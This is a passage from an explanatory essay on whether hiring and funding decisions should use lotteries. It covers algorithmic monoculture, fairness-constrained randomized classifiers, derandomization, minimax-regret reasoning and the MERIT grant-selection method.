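These results support using different algorithms, but they don't support lotteries, because a draw makes employers' decisions differ without giving any employer new information about the applicants. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that the results assume independent errors, which is unrealistic if vendors train on overlapping data.

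Pooling independent information can work even better. Hedden and Raghavan simulated 1,000 candidates and firms with independent estimates of the candidates' quality. Firms did best when they all used the average of everyone's estimates, slightly worse when each used its own, and worst when they all shared a single estimate. But averaging produces one ranking for the whole market again. An employer with ten models can average them to reduce mistakes or draw one at random to spread the mistakes among more people.

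The total loss from uniformity may also be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it models. Hedden and Raghavan report a related result that firms acting in their own interest achieve at least half of the best possible total welfare, and usually much more. This is only a weak guarantee about the quality of hiring, and it doesn't address who gets left out.

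### People can take only one job

Hedden and Raghavan's main objection is that monoculture doesn't increase the number of people without jobs. Suppose 100 people apply to three employers with 25 jobs each. If the employers share a ranking, the first hires the top 25, the second the next 25 and the third the 25 after that, which leaves 25 unemployed. If the employers hold independent lotteries and keep drawing until they fill every job, 25 people are still unemployed. The earlier figures of 75% and 42% count rejections before people with more than one offer turn down the extras.

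A lottery can still change who is left out. A shared ranking leaves out the same bottom quarter every year unless the ranking changes. Hedden and Raghavan reply that using different algorithms doesn't guarantee turnover either. Suppose one employer ranks three candidates A, B, C, and another ranks them C, B, A. Each hires one person, so A and C get jobs and B, who is second on both lists, doesn't. If both employers reverse their rankings the next year, B is left out again. This is a good argument against relying on different fixed rankings, but it doesn't apply to lotteries, because a new draw each year would give B a new chance.

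They also argue that intermediate chances aren't always fairer than certainty. If two candidates' claims entitle them to chances of 0.9 and 0.1 of getting a job, giving it to the stronger candidate comes closer to those chances than tossing a fair coin, but a weighted lottery could match them exactly.

The objection about the number of jobs is strongest in a market where everyone applies everywhere and every job gets filled. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that real markets are messier. People apply to only some employers, and someone who keeps getting rejected may run out of savings or stop looking before reaching an employer who would have hired them. An extra interview can matter in such a market even if the number of jobs is fixed.

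The objection also fails for goods that people can accumulate. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of film awards, where every jury could choose the same actor. A scientist can likewise hold several research grants at once, so if funders shared a ranking, more scientists could end up without any.

### How uniform are real hiring tools?

The best evidence on hiring comes from pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its records for 2018 to 2022, covering about 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers. Pymetrics used 555 models for 1,746 positions, and employers were very likely to reject applicants whom a model didn't recommend.

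Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so four independent decisions would have left only about 3% of people with no recommendation. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4% got none, which is also more than independent decisions would produce.

Some of this agreement may be justified, because weaker applicants should do worse everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of applicants' quality, so they couldn't tell how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes. They compared the results with an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies and found a pattern of rejections close to what independent decisions would produce. But the résumés in that experiment were about equally appealing by design, which removed most of the differences in quality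 that employers could have agreed on. The contrast is therefore weak evidence that the shared vendor caused the extra rejections.

The shared data probably also contributed. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused the results for later applications. Someone who played badly once was stuck with that result at every employer for most of a year. Letting applicants play again might help them more than drawing lots between models that all use the same bad result.

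Bommasani and colleagues also ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of the models. Even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 of them. But people can't apply everywhere. When the researchers simulated people applying to a plausible range of positions, each person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection by every model below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

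These models scored games, and résumé screening may work differently. Employers who screen with different language models may not get independent opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models' answers are strongly correlated even when they are wrong, so if one model misjudges an applicant, another is more likely to do so too.

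## Why do fairness constraints produce randomized classifiers?

Some of the best-known methods in fair machine learning produce a randomized classifier, a rule that assigns each person a probability of a positive decision and then draws the decision using that probability, although Jain and colleagues describe the field's tools as almost exclusively deterministic. The researchers who developed these methods wanted a rule that met a condition such as equal error rates for two groups, and they found that the best such rule was random. The designers of random classifier ensembles, by contrast, set out to make decisions by chance.

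### Similar people, similar chances

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a classifier should treat similar people similarly, a standard now known as individual fairness. They start with a metric $d(x,y)$, which measures how different two people are for the task at hand. If $M(x)$ is person $x$'s probability of a positive decision, every pair of people must satisfy

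$$|M(x) - M(y)| \le d(x,y)$$

This is a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how fast one quantity can change as another does. Here it prevents a small difference between people from causing a large difference in their chances.

A hard cutoff breaks the condition because it gives people just above it a probability of 1 and people just below it 0. Suppose the distance between any two of the five job applicants is five times the gap between their scores. B (0.72) and C (0.70) are then 0.1 apart, so their chances may differ by at most 0.1, but argmax makes them differ by 1. A cutoff is acceptable only where the applicants on either side of it are at least 1 apart. D (0.68) and E (0.30) are 1.9 apart, so a company with four places could take A, B, C and D.

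Many rules can satisfy the condition, including one that gives everybody the same chance. Dwork and colleagues choose the one with the lowest expected loss, using linear programming, a method for optimizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. For the company with two places, the best rule gives A a place, B, C and D chances of 43%, 33% and 23%, and E no chance. The expected number of successes is 1.604, compared with 1.62 for argmax.

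These numbers depend heavily on the metric. If the distance were just the gap in scores, A's chance would fall to 64% and the expected total to 1.51. If it were fifty times the gap, argmax would satisfy the condition. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the metric one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They suggest that a regulator might impose the metric or a civil rights organization might propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision.

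Cutoffs cause a similar problem when people can work to improve their scores. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) models a case where people slightly below the cutoff work to reach it, while people further away give up. Where the two groups meet, one person spends effort worth almost the full value of a place and gets it, while a nearly identical person makes no effort and is rejected. Drawing the cutoff at random makes both effort and decisions vary more gradually between people, as long as the draw doesn't concentrate on a narrow range. Unlike the applicants in Geary and Gouk's work, people in this model respond to the cutoff after it is drawn, so the draw isn't meant to make them uncertain about it.

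Zuo and Khalili measured unfairness as the largest difference in expected decisions between two people, divided by the distance between them. For 5,000 simulated borrowers based on American credit scores, their strictest limit cut this measure from 4.42 to 0.10, while the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. Predicting which law students would pass the bar exam was harder, and even the loosest limit reduced the F1 score for that task from 0.680 to 0.587.

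### Matching error rates between groups

Other fairness conditions compare groups. Demographic parity requires a classifier to accept the same share of each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that this rules out a perfectly accurate classifier when one group has a larger share of qualified people.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalized odds, which requires a classifier to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate in every group. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people the classifier accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people it accepts. A perfect classifier always meets this requirement because its rates are 100% and 0% in every group.

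Suppose a bank's rule has a true positive rate of 0.80 in group A and 0.60 in group B, and a false positive rate of 0.20 in both. The bank can't bring B up to A's level without better information. Accepting a random half of the B members it now rejects would raise B's true positive rate to 0.80, but also B's false positive rate to 0.60.

The bank can, however, make its decisions about group A worse. For each member of A, it follows the original rule with probability $w$, accepts regardless with probability $a$, and rejects regardless with probability $r$. To match group B, it needs

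$$0.80w + a = 0.60, \qquad 0.20w + a = 0.20, \qquad w + a + r = 1$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $0.60w = 0.40$, so $w = 2/3$. Then $a = 1/15$ and $r = 4/15$.

Out of every 100 qualified members of group A, the bank now accepts 60 on average instead of 80. It still accepts 20 of every 100 unqualified members, though not all the same people. Qualified members of A have lost loans, and nobody in B has gained one. Philosophers call this leveling down. If the bank had a fixed number of loans, it could offer the freed loans to other people, but this would change the error rates, so it would have to recalculate the mixture.

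Hardt and colleagues defend equalized odds on the grounds that it gives the bank a reason to collect better data about the worst-served group, since the bank can perform no better than it does on that group. They describe this as shifting the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker. This may work in the long run, but until then qualified members of group A share the burden, and they have no control over what data the bank collects.

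The bank can lose less accuracy if it has a score for each person instead of just a yes or no. Lowering the cutoff raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, and plotting one against the other gives a group's ROC curve. If the two groups' curves don't meet at a useful point, the bank can use two cutoffs for one group. It accepts people in that group who score above the higher cutoff, rejects those below the lower one, and draws lots with fixed odds for those in between. Perhaps only that group has to face this partial lottery.

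A weaker condition, equal opportunity, requires only that the true positive rates match. If the curves have no jumps, the bank can then usually set one fixed cutoff for each group and doesn't need a lottery.

### Why constrained training returns a mixture

Adjusting a finished model in this way requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, and an institution may not have that information. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) apply the fairness constraint during training instead. Their method produces a probability distribution over classifiers and draws one at random for each prediction.

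Suppose two classifiers each misclassify 10% of applicants. One accepts men at a rate ten percentage points higher than women's, and the other does the reverse, so neither satisfies demographic parity. If the institution chooses between them by coin toss for each applicant, men and women have the same chance of acceptance and the error rate is still 10%. Any single classifier that satisfies parity might make more errors.

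This doesn't contradict the averaging argument, because the constraint forbids using either classifier alone.

If the institution tosses the coin once and uses the same classifier for everyone, one sex ends up with a ten-point advantage, so parity holds only ex ante. If it tosses separately for each of several thousand applicants, the two sexes' actual acceptance rates will probably be close.

Agarwal and colleagues find the mixture by treating training as a game between two players. One chooses a classifier, or a distribution $Q$ over classifiers, and the other chooses a penalty $\lambda_k$ for each fairness constraint. If $v_k(Q)$ is the amount by which $Q$ exceeds the limit set by constraint $k$, the first player tries to minimize, and the second to maximize,

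$$L(Q,\lambda) = \text{error}(Q) + \sum_k \lambda_k v_k(Q)$$

In each round, the first player trains an ordinary classifier, with the current penalties factored into how heavily each mistake counts. The second player then raises the penalties on the constraints that this classifier violates. If the classifier favors men, the penalty for favoring men grows until a later classifier favors women, and then the penalties start to shift back. The players may never settle on a single choice, but their average choices approach an equilibrium. The algorithm stops when neither player could gain more than a small preset amount by switching. It then averages all the rounds, so a classifier that appeared in a tenth of them has a one-in-ten chance of making each decision.

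### When a coin saves accuracy

Agarwal (a different Agarwal) and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, studied a designer who knows the population's statistics and everyone's group, and can use any rule. They proved that the most accurate rule satisfying demographic parity ranks the members of each group by their probability of being qualified and accepts the same share of each group from the top. The rule needs a lottery for at most one set of tied people in each group. They proved similar results for rules that equalize only the true positive rate or only the false positive rate.

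Their example shows how much a lottery can save. Scaled up to 80 people, it has 40 in each group:

| Group | Record | People | Qualified | Best fair rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong | 40 | 30 | Accept half by lot |
| B | Strong | 20 | 10 | Accept all |
| B | Weak | 20 | 0 | Reject all |

Everyone in group A has the same record, so a deterministic rule based on records and group membership has to accept all of them or none. Demographic parity then requires it to do the same to group B, and either way it is wrong about 40 people. The lottery accepts half of each group and is wrong about 30 people on average. With no fairness constraint, the best rule would be wrong about 20, so the lottery halves the number of errors that parity adds, from 20 to 10.

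The lottery helps because so many people are tied. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) likewise connects the gap between random and deterministic classifiers to people who share the same estimated probability. If almost everyone has a different score and the designer can set a separate cutoff for each group, a fixed cutoff can accept nearly any share of a group, so a lottery has almost no advantage. The mixtures of Agarwal and colleagues can still help without ties, because their method is limited to a particular family of models and may not have access to people's group membership.

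### Identical people, different decisions

In the example with 80 people, the institution accepts 20 members of group A and rejects 20 others with the same record. Any reason it gives a rejected person would also apply to someone it accepted. The same person may also get a different decision on another day. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) say in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that this violates intuitive notions of fairness.

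This objection is weak when places are scarce, because some of the identical applicants must go without under any rule. It is much stronger against the bank, which was willing to lend to 80% of the qualified members of group A and now turns some of them away by lot. The bank is using the lottery to make its error rates match, not to divide up a scarce good. If it has only yes-or-no predictions to work with, its strongest applicants in group A are as likely to lose their loans as those who barely qualified.

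People could also reapply until they succeed. A member of group A whom the bank's original rule rejects has a 1/15 chance of getting a loan each time, and about an even chance of being accepted at least once in ten applications. Wu and colleagues make the same point about attackers, who will probably get a wrong answer at least once in a few hundred attempts from a classifier that is right 99% of the time about a particular case.

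Another problem is that a randomized classifier normally makes a separate draw for each person, so it can't guarantee that the right number of people win. If the company in the partial lottery drew separately for B, C and D, with a one-in-three chance each, it would fill exactly two places only 44% of the time. It would leave a place empty 30% of the time and promise too many places 26% of the time.

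The fairness conditions above restrict people's chances but don't require separate draws, so this problem has a simple solution. Goldberg and colleagues suggest systematic sampling. The organizer lays everyone's probabilities end to end along a line whose length equals the number of places. The organizer then picks a random point in the first unit and selects whoever is at that point and at each whole unit after it. In the example, a starting point of 0.5 selects A at 0.5 and C at 1.5. Everyone keeps the intended chance, and the company always fills exactly two places.

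### Taking the randomness out again

Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, looked for deterministic rules that closely imitate a randomized classifier. One of their methods uses a hash function, a fixed formula that turns each person's record into a random-looking number between 0 and 1. The program accepts the person if the randomized classifier's probability of accepting them is at least that number. The same record always gets the same decision, so reapplying with it is pointless. Among many people with different records and a 0.6 probability of acceptance, the program accepts about 60%, so the group's overall rates stay close to what the designer intended.

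Hashing imitates a lottery poorly when many people share a record. In the example with 80 people, the hash would accept all 40 members of group A or none of them, so it fails in the kind of case where Agarwal and Deshpande showed that a lottery helps. The institution could add a unique value, such as an ID number, to the data it hashes. That would split the group and still prevent reapplication, but people with identical qualifications would again get different decisions.

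Hashing can also give different decisions to people who are similar but not identical. Wu and colleagues show that it is close to the worst possible method in this respect. They construct populations of nearly identical people, to whom the randomized classifier gives probabilities close to one half. After hashing, any two people get different decisions about half the time. A rejected applicant who changes a minor detail might therefore get a new number and a different decision, unless the program first rounds the data into broad categories.

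The institution could instead draw one random number for everybody and accept each person whose probability is at least that high. Two people with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.62 would then get different decisions only 2% of the time. This keeps individual fairness ex ante, but once drawn, the number is a fixed cutoff, and people just above and below it always get opposite decisions.

Drawing a single random number for a whole group also makes the group's rates much less predictable. In the bank example, members of group A have an 11/15 chance of a loan if the original rule accepts them and a 1/15 chance if it rejects them. With a single number, the bank accepts everyone in the group, follows the original rule or rejects everyone. The group's true positive rate is then 100%, 80% or 0%, never the 60% needed to match group B.

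Wu and colleagues propose a compromise called locality-sensitive hashing. It sorts people into buckets so that the chance of two people landing in different buckets equals the distance between them, then gives each bucket its own random-looking cutoff. Similar people usually share a cutoff, and using many cutoffs keeps the overall rates steadier than using one would. If the original classifier satisfies the Lipschitz condition, the expected difference between two people's decisions is at most about 1.5 times the distance between them.

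In one of their examples, there is at least a 75% chance of drawing a rule that gives both members the same decision in at least 76% of all pairs within a distance of 0.05. That still allows nearly a quarter of these very similar pairs to get different decisions. The method also works only for metrics that have a suitable hash function.

Cotter and colleagues suggested that treating similar people alike may conflict with fairness between groups. In one of their experiments, sorting people into more bins improved the group measures but made decisions about similar people less consistent. A peer reviewer replied that this doesn't show that group fairness requires the inconsistency (NeurIPS, 2019).

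Researchers were still using randomized classifiers in 2025 and 2026. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2025) describes a method for converting a trained model into a randomized classifier without retraining it. The method can enforce fairness, and it can also limit how often the model declines to make a prediction or how many decisions change after an update. Its guarantees hold with limited data, whereas Agarwal and Deshpande assumed full knowledge of the population.

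However, the amount of randomness can be small. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) reports that its method for adjusting a finished model to meet group constraints gives nearly deterministic results. An institution that needs a fully deterministic rule can choose the most probable answer, though this may slightly reduce accuracy or violate the constraint. This does not work for individual fairness, because choosing the more probable of two answers brings back a hard cutoff at a probability of one half. Zuo and Khalili therefore keep the random draw. So do Goldberg and colleagues, whose smooth lotteries limit how much a small change in one review can alter candidates' chances.

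## Does a lottery protect against the worst case?

The averaging argument assumes that a company can say how likely each possibility is. Suppose it can't. It has one place and two applicants, B and C, and knows only that one of them is stronger. A correct pick scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

| Rule | If B is stronger | If C is stronger | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
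| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The coin's entries are chances of a correct pick. If the company picks B with probability $p$, it is right with probability $p$ when B is stronger and $1-p$ when C is stronger. The lower of these two chances is highest when $p$ is one half, as with the coin. The maximin rule, which chooses the option with the best worst-case result, therefore favors the coin over both fixed choices.

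### Bad results and missed chances

This guarantee depends on what the company measures. Suppose it measures the chance of success, which could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95 for each applicant. In the worst case, both applicants have a 0.45 chance, and flipping a coin does no better than picking B.

The company may worry less about a weak pool, which it can't help, than about passing over a better applicant. Regret measures this loss as the best result available, given the truth, minus the result of the actual choice. The minimax regret rule chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. If B is at 0.95 and C at 0.45, picking C has a regret of 0.50, while a coin flip between them has an expected regret of 0.25. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) explains that minimax regret is appealing because a rule with a small maximum regret is close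 to optimal whatever the truth is.

The two criteria agree in the table above because a correct pick, worth 1, is always available. They can disagree when one option is safe. Suppose the company knows that B's chance of success is 0.72 and that C's is somewhere between 0.45 and 0.95, but has no idea where. Under maximin, the company picks B, because any chance of picking C lowers the worst case.

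Under minimax regret, the company uses a lottery. Its regret could be as high as 0.23 if it picks B and 0.27 if it picks C. If the company picks C with probability $p$, its expected regret is $0.27p$ when C is as weak as possible and $0.23(1-p)$ when C is as strong as possible. These are equal at $p = 0.46$, where both are about 0.124.

Let $M_B$ be the most by which B could be better than C, and $M_C$ the most by which C could be better than B. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the smallest achievable maximum regret with and without a lottery:

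$$\text{lottery: } \frac{M_B M_C}{M_B + M_C} \qquad\qquad \text{fixed choice: } \min(M_B, M_C)$$

A lottery can therefore reduce the maximum regret by at most half, and it does so only when the two possible mistakes are equally large. If C could be up to 0.02 better or up to 0.27 worse, the lottery lowers the maximum regret only from 0.020 to 0.019.

### After the coin lands

If the coin lands on B, the company picks B, who may be the weaker applicant, so the worst case is 0 again. The toss doesn't seem to have protected anyone.

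The disagreement is about the order of two calculations. Let $s$ be the unknown fact of who is stronger, and $u$ the value of a pick:

$$\min_s \tfrac{1}{2}\left[u(B,s) + u(C,s)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\min_s u(B,s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\min_s u(C,s) = 0$$

The first calculation averages over the two sides of the coin and then finds the worst case, while the second finds the worst case for each side and then averages.

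Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, develop a theory of people who reason in the second way. Suppose someone who knows little about Athens or Beijing has to choose one of the cities and bet that it is at least 20°C there. If they toss a coin to choose, they face unknown odds whether it lands heads or tails. They also have two cities to think about instead of one, so the theory predicts that they will prefer to pick a bet directly.

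The first calculation gives the right chance of a correct pick only if the result of the draw doesn't affect how well each candidate would do. If a manager who resents the lottery refuses to train whoever wins, the winner may do badly no matter who it is. The calculation still holds if an opponent knows the odds in advance, but not if the opponent can see the result and then act on it.

Whether the company should judge by that chance depends partly on whether it is setting a policy or making one decision. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2026) makes a similar distinction for people who combine several sources of information without knowing how the sources are correlated. It suggests that setting the worst case before any evidence arrives suits a guideline for a whole population, while setting it afterward may suit a single case.

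Their results also show that a cautious decision-maker doesn't always need a lottery. When there are two possible truths and two actions, such as treating a patient or not, following the single best source and ignoring the others gives the best worst-case guarantee.

### One choice or thousands

If the company faces 10,000 separate pairs like B and C and tosses a coin for each, it will make between 4,900 and 5,100 correct picks about 95% of the time. This holds no matter how the stronger applicants are distributed, as long as the tosses don't affect who is stronger. A fixed rule, such as always taking whoever applied first, could be wrong every time, and so could a single toss that decides whether to take the first or the second applicant in every pair.

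The economist Charles Manski has applied the same idea to medicine. Suppose a planner has 1,000 patients, an established treatment that works for 72% of them, and a new one that works for somewhere between 45% and 95%. Under minimax regret, 460 patients get the new treatment and 540 get the old one. If the new treatment works for only 45%, about 124 fewer patients recover than if everyone had received the old one. If it works for 95%, about 124 fewer recover than if everyone had received the new one. Giving everyone the old treatment risks losing up to 230 recoveries, and giving everyone the new one risks losing up to 270.

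*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) compares maximin and minimax regret in a problem of this kind. Maximin still assigns every patient to the same treatment, while minimax regret splits patients between treatments to balance the two possible errors.

The planner has diversified like an investor. The shares are fixed, and chance only determines which patients are in which group. A single draw that gave everyone the new treatment with probability 0.46 would have the same expected regret, but if that treatment were as bad as possible, the draw would lead to a loss of either 270 recoveries or none. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) encounters this equivalence in modeling a planner who dislikes splitting a population, because such a planner could avoid the penalty for splitting by treating the fraction as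 a probability.

Splitting patients between treatments protects the planner's total outcome, but each patient still gets only one treatment. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms calling for "equal treatment of equals" often rule out such a split. Giving similar patients equal chances at each treatment satisfies that norm before the draw, but not afterward, when they receive different treatments.

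Better evidence can also remove the need for a split. Suppose a trial estimates the difference between two treatments with a standard error of $\sigma$, but the planner's patients differ from the trial's participants, so the true difference for them could be up to $k$ higher or lower. According to *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023), Stoye showed that if $k$ is below about $1.25\sigma$, using whichever treatment did better in the trial minimizes the maximum expected regret. The trial's sampling error already makes that choice somewhat random. Above that level, the best rule splits the patients between the treatments, and a planner who penalizes the square of regret should split them at any value of $k$.

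A planner might even split a population when the effects are known. *Leave No One Undermined* (2025) considers planners who dislike unequal regret. Suppose a treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.3 for half the patients and lowers it by 0.2 for the other half, and the planner can't tell the halves apart. Treating everyone does the most good on average but puts all the regret on the second half. A planner who minimizes the average squared regret would treat about 69% of patients.

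Retailers can also diversify by charging different prices in different regions. Guan and Mišić (2023), in *Randomized Robust Price Optimization*, suggest that a firm with 50 regions could carry out a lottery over three sets of prices, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, by using them in 10, 15 and 25 regions. In tests on grocery data, mixing prices raised worst-case revenue by up to 92%.

They also identify "randomization-proof" problems. A firm doesn't need to randomize among prices if it can charge a single price between them that earns at least their average revenue, whatever demand turns out to be. A company filling one job doesn't have an in-between option, because it can't appoint someone halfway between B and C.

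### How MERIT sets the odds

Goldberg and colleagues extend the coin-toss reasoning to thousands of candidates with a method called MERIT (Maximin Efficient Randomized Interval Top-k). MERIT starts with an interval for each candidate, running from the lowest to the highest quality that the evidence allows. For example, a funder could use the range of the review scores, or the range of the averages recalculated with each reviewer left out in turn.

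MERIT then compares the candidates' intervals. If one candidate's interval lies entirely above another's, that candidate is better. If the intervals overlap, the order of the two candidates is unknown. The result is a partial order, and any complete ranking that agrees with it could be true.

Finally, MERIT looks for selection probabilities $p_i$ that add up to the number of places, $k$, and maximize the expected number of true top-$k$ candidates under the least favorable ranking $\sigma$:

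$$\max_p \; \min_\sigma \; \sum_i p_i \, \mathbf{1}\{\sigma(i) \le k\}$$

The term in braces counts a candidate only if $\sigma$ ranks them among the top $k$. Suppose the five job applicants have these intervals, centered on their scores:

| Applicant | Interval | Chance with one place | Chance with two places |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85–0.95 | 1/2 | 1 |
| B | 0.56–0.88 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| C | 0.62–0.78 | 0 | 1/3 |
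| D | 0.60–0.76 | 0 | 1/3 |
| E | 0.20–0.40 | 0 | 0 |

With two places to fill, A is in the top two under every possible ranking, and the other top applicant could be B, C or D. MERIT therefore produces the partial lottery from the five-applicant example. This lottery selects at least 1⅓ of the true top two on average, while argmax picks A and B, which guarantees only one of the true top two.

With one place, only A or B could be the best, so each gets a 1/2 chance. Adding a second place lowers B's chance to 1/3, which B might reasonably resent. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no method can always maximize the worst case and also ensure that extra places never reduce anyone's chance. The Swiss National Science Foundation's method has the same flaw. With its 2020 data, funding 90 proposals instead of 89 would have cut some proposals' chances from 0.75 to 0.524. MERIT can avoid such drops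 by building up the chances one place at a time, but this may weaken its worst-case guarantee.

MERIT must also satisfy ex post validity, which means a candidate may win only if every clearly stronger candidate also wins. Several funders, including the British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation, draw lots among all proposals above a quality threshold. Such a draw could violate this condition by funding C and rejecting A. MERIT checks each clearly ranked pair and moves probability from the weaker candidate to the stronger until the stronger is certain to win or the weaker has no chance. This never lowers the guarantee, because whenever the weaker candidate belongs in the true top $k$, the stronger one does too.

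The number of possible top-$k$ groups grows too fast for a computer to list them all, so MERIT starts with none. In each round, it finds a group for which its current odds do badly, adds that group to the problem and solves it again. In tests with up to 11,520 papers, it needed fewer than 30 rounds and took less than five minutes on a laptop.

### Where MERIT helps

Goldberg and colleagues tested MERIT on 353 Swiss grant proposals, 4,035 accepted papers competing for longer talks at the NeurIPS 2024 conference, and 11,520 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. In the worst case, the share of true top candidates that MERIT selected was up to 0.19 higher than with the Swiss foundation's method. Argmax sometimes did very badly, with a worst case close to zero when the researchers removed 40% of the Swiss reviews and allowed each missing score to take any value on the scale.

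MERIT was bound to win these comparisons because it maximizes the quantity they measure, so only the size of the gap is informative. When the researchers generated reviews from the Swiss foundation's statistical model, MERIT selected about as many top proposals on average as the foundation's lottery or a fixed choice based on the model. When they added a kind of reviewer error that the model left out, all three methods got worse but remained about equal. This is some evidence against the idea that a lottery gives better results on average when a funder's model is wrong.

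On the original Swiss data, the two lotteries were nearly the same. MERIT accepted 28.3% of proposals outright and gave another 3.4% an even chance, while the foundation's method accepted 28.0% and gave 3.7% a 0.54 chance. They differed more on NeurIPS papers with intervals from a statistical model. The foundation's method gave 27.5% of those papers the same 0.20 chance, while MERIT gave the papers in its lottery chances ranging from 0.16 to 0.83.

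MERIT's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its intervals. If every reviewer undervalues unusual projects, the intervals for those projects will be too low. Goldberg and colleagues suggest using evidence from experiments on reviewer prejudice to widen the intervals, but a funder can do this only for biases that someone has measured. The intervals also don't help if the scores measure the wrong thing. Quantilizers, which are agents that choose at random among highly rated actions, are meant to limit that problem.

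### Risk measures that reward a coin toss

Many institutions are cautious without planning for the worst case. A common measure of risk, conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average loss over a chosen worst share of outcomes, such as the worst tenth.

*Distributional dynamic risk measures in Markov decision processes* (Cheng and Jaimungal, 2022) gives an example with two plans. Plan 1 costs 5 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Plan 2 costs 1.4 with probability 0.5 and otherwise nothing. The decision-maker measures risk in two ways and uses the higher result. The first measure is 80% of the average cost plus 20% of the average cost over the worst tenth of outcomes. The second is the average cost over the worst half of outcomes.

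| Choice | 80% average, 20% worst tenth | Worst half | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Plan 2 | 0.84 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Coin toss | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The coin toss has a lower risk than either plan because each plan does badly by a different standard, just as B and C are wrong picks under different facts. Cheng and Jaimungal compare the choice of standard to the move of an opponent who knows the odds but not which plan the draw has picked.

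If plans are judged by a single CVaR standard, where lower is better, choosing between them by coin toss never helps. The CVaR of the resulting mixture is at least the weighted average of the plans' own CVaRs, so at least one plan is as good as the mixture.

A lottery often doesn't improve the worst case, even in settings where it can. Sadana and Delage (2020), in *The Value of Randomized Strategies in Distributionally Robust Risk Averse Network Interdiction*, study an agency that blocks routes to reduce smuggling without knowing the probabilities of different traffic conditions. A fixed plan was often best by worst-case CVaR. Where randomizing did better, it improved that measure by 4% on average.

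They also show that a method can overrate a lottery by ignoring the risk in the draw itself. Suppose the agency can block two of three routes: two tunnels that carry 10 units each and a bridge that carries 9. Repairs will cut one tunnel to 6, but nobody knows which, and snow has an even chance of cutting the bridge to 5. If the agency blocks both tunnels, 9 or 5 units get through with equal probability. If it blocks the bridge and a tunnel chosen by coin toss, 10 or 6 get through with equal probability, which is worse.

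But a method that averages over the coin before measuring risk counts the coin toss as 8 units, whichever tunnel is under repair. It compares this with the 9 units that get through on a bad day if both tunnels are blocked, and recommends the coin. MERIT's guarantee also averages over the draw. This averaging matters less to a funder awarding hundreds of grants than to one awarding a single large grant.

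### Why not estimate the odds?

A Bayesian would ask why the company should act as if someone had arranged the facts to defeat it. If the company has no idea whether B or C is stronger, it can give each a probability of one half. The averaging argument then applies again, as in Goldberg and colleagues' own Proposition 2.1, so flipping a coin has no advantage over picking B.

MERIT can discard much of the information in the intervals, as the table shows. When there is only one place, it tosses a fair coin between A and B because their intervals overlap between 0.85 and 0.88. If every value within an interval is equally likely and the two applicants' values are independent, B has only a 1.4% chance of being stronger. Under these assumptions, tossing the coin instead of picking A lowers the expected chance of success from 0.90 to 0.81. If B's interval had ended at 0.84, MERIT would have picked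 A for certain. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that relying only on the order of the intervals may be a poor choice when a well-calibrated model exists.

A defender of MERIT can reply that "equally likely" is also an assumption, one the company may have no evidence for. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. This reply works well for B and C, whose intervals have nearly the same center, because a small change in the assumed probabilities could reverse their order. It is weak for A and B because B comes out ahead only under very strange assumptions. MERIT treats the two pairs alike because its rule depends only on whether intervals overlap, not on how much.

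## Can randomizing limit the harm from a wrong objective?

Even precise scores can measure the wrong thing, in which case the highest scorers may be the candidates whom the scores overrate most.

### How selection finds the errors

Suppose ten applicants each have a true chance of success of 0.70, and a company's estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.10 too high or 0.10 too low. The highest score will be 0.80 unless all ten estimates are too low, which happens about one time in a thousand. A company that picks the highest scorer will therefore usually expect a 0.80 chance of success when the true chance is 0.70. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the item most.

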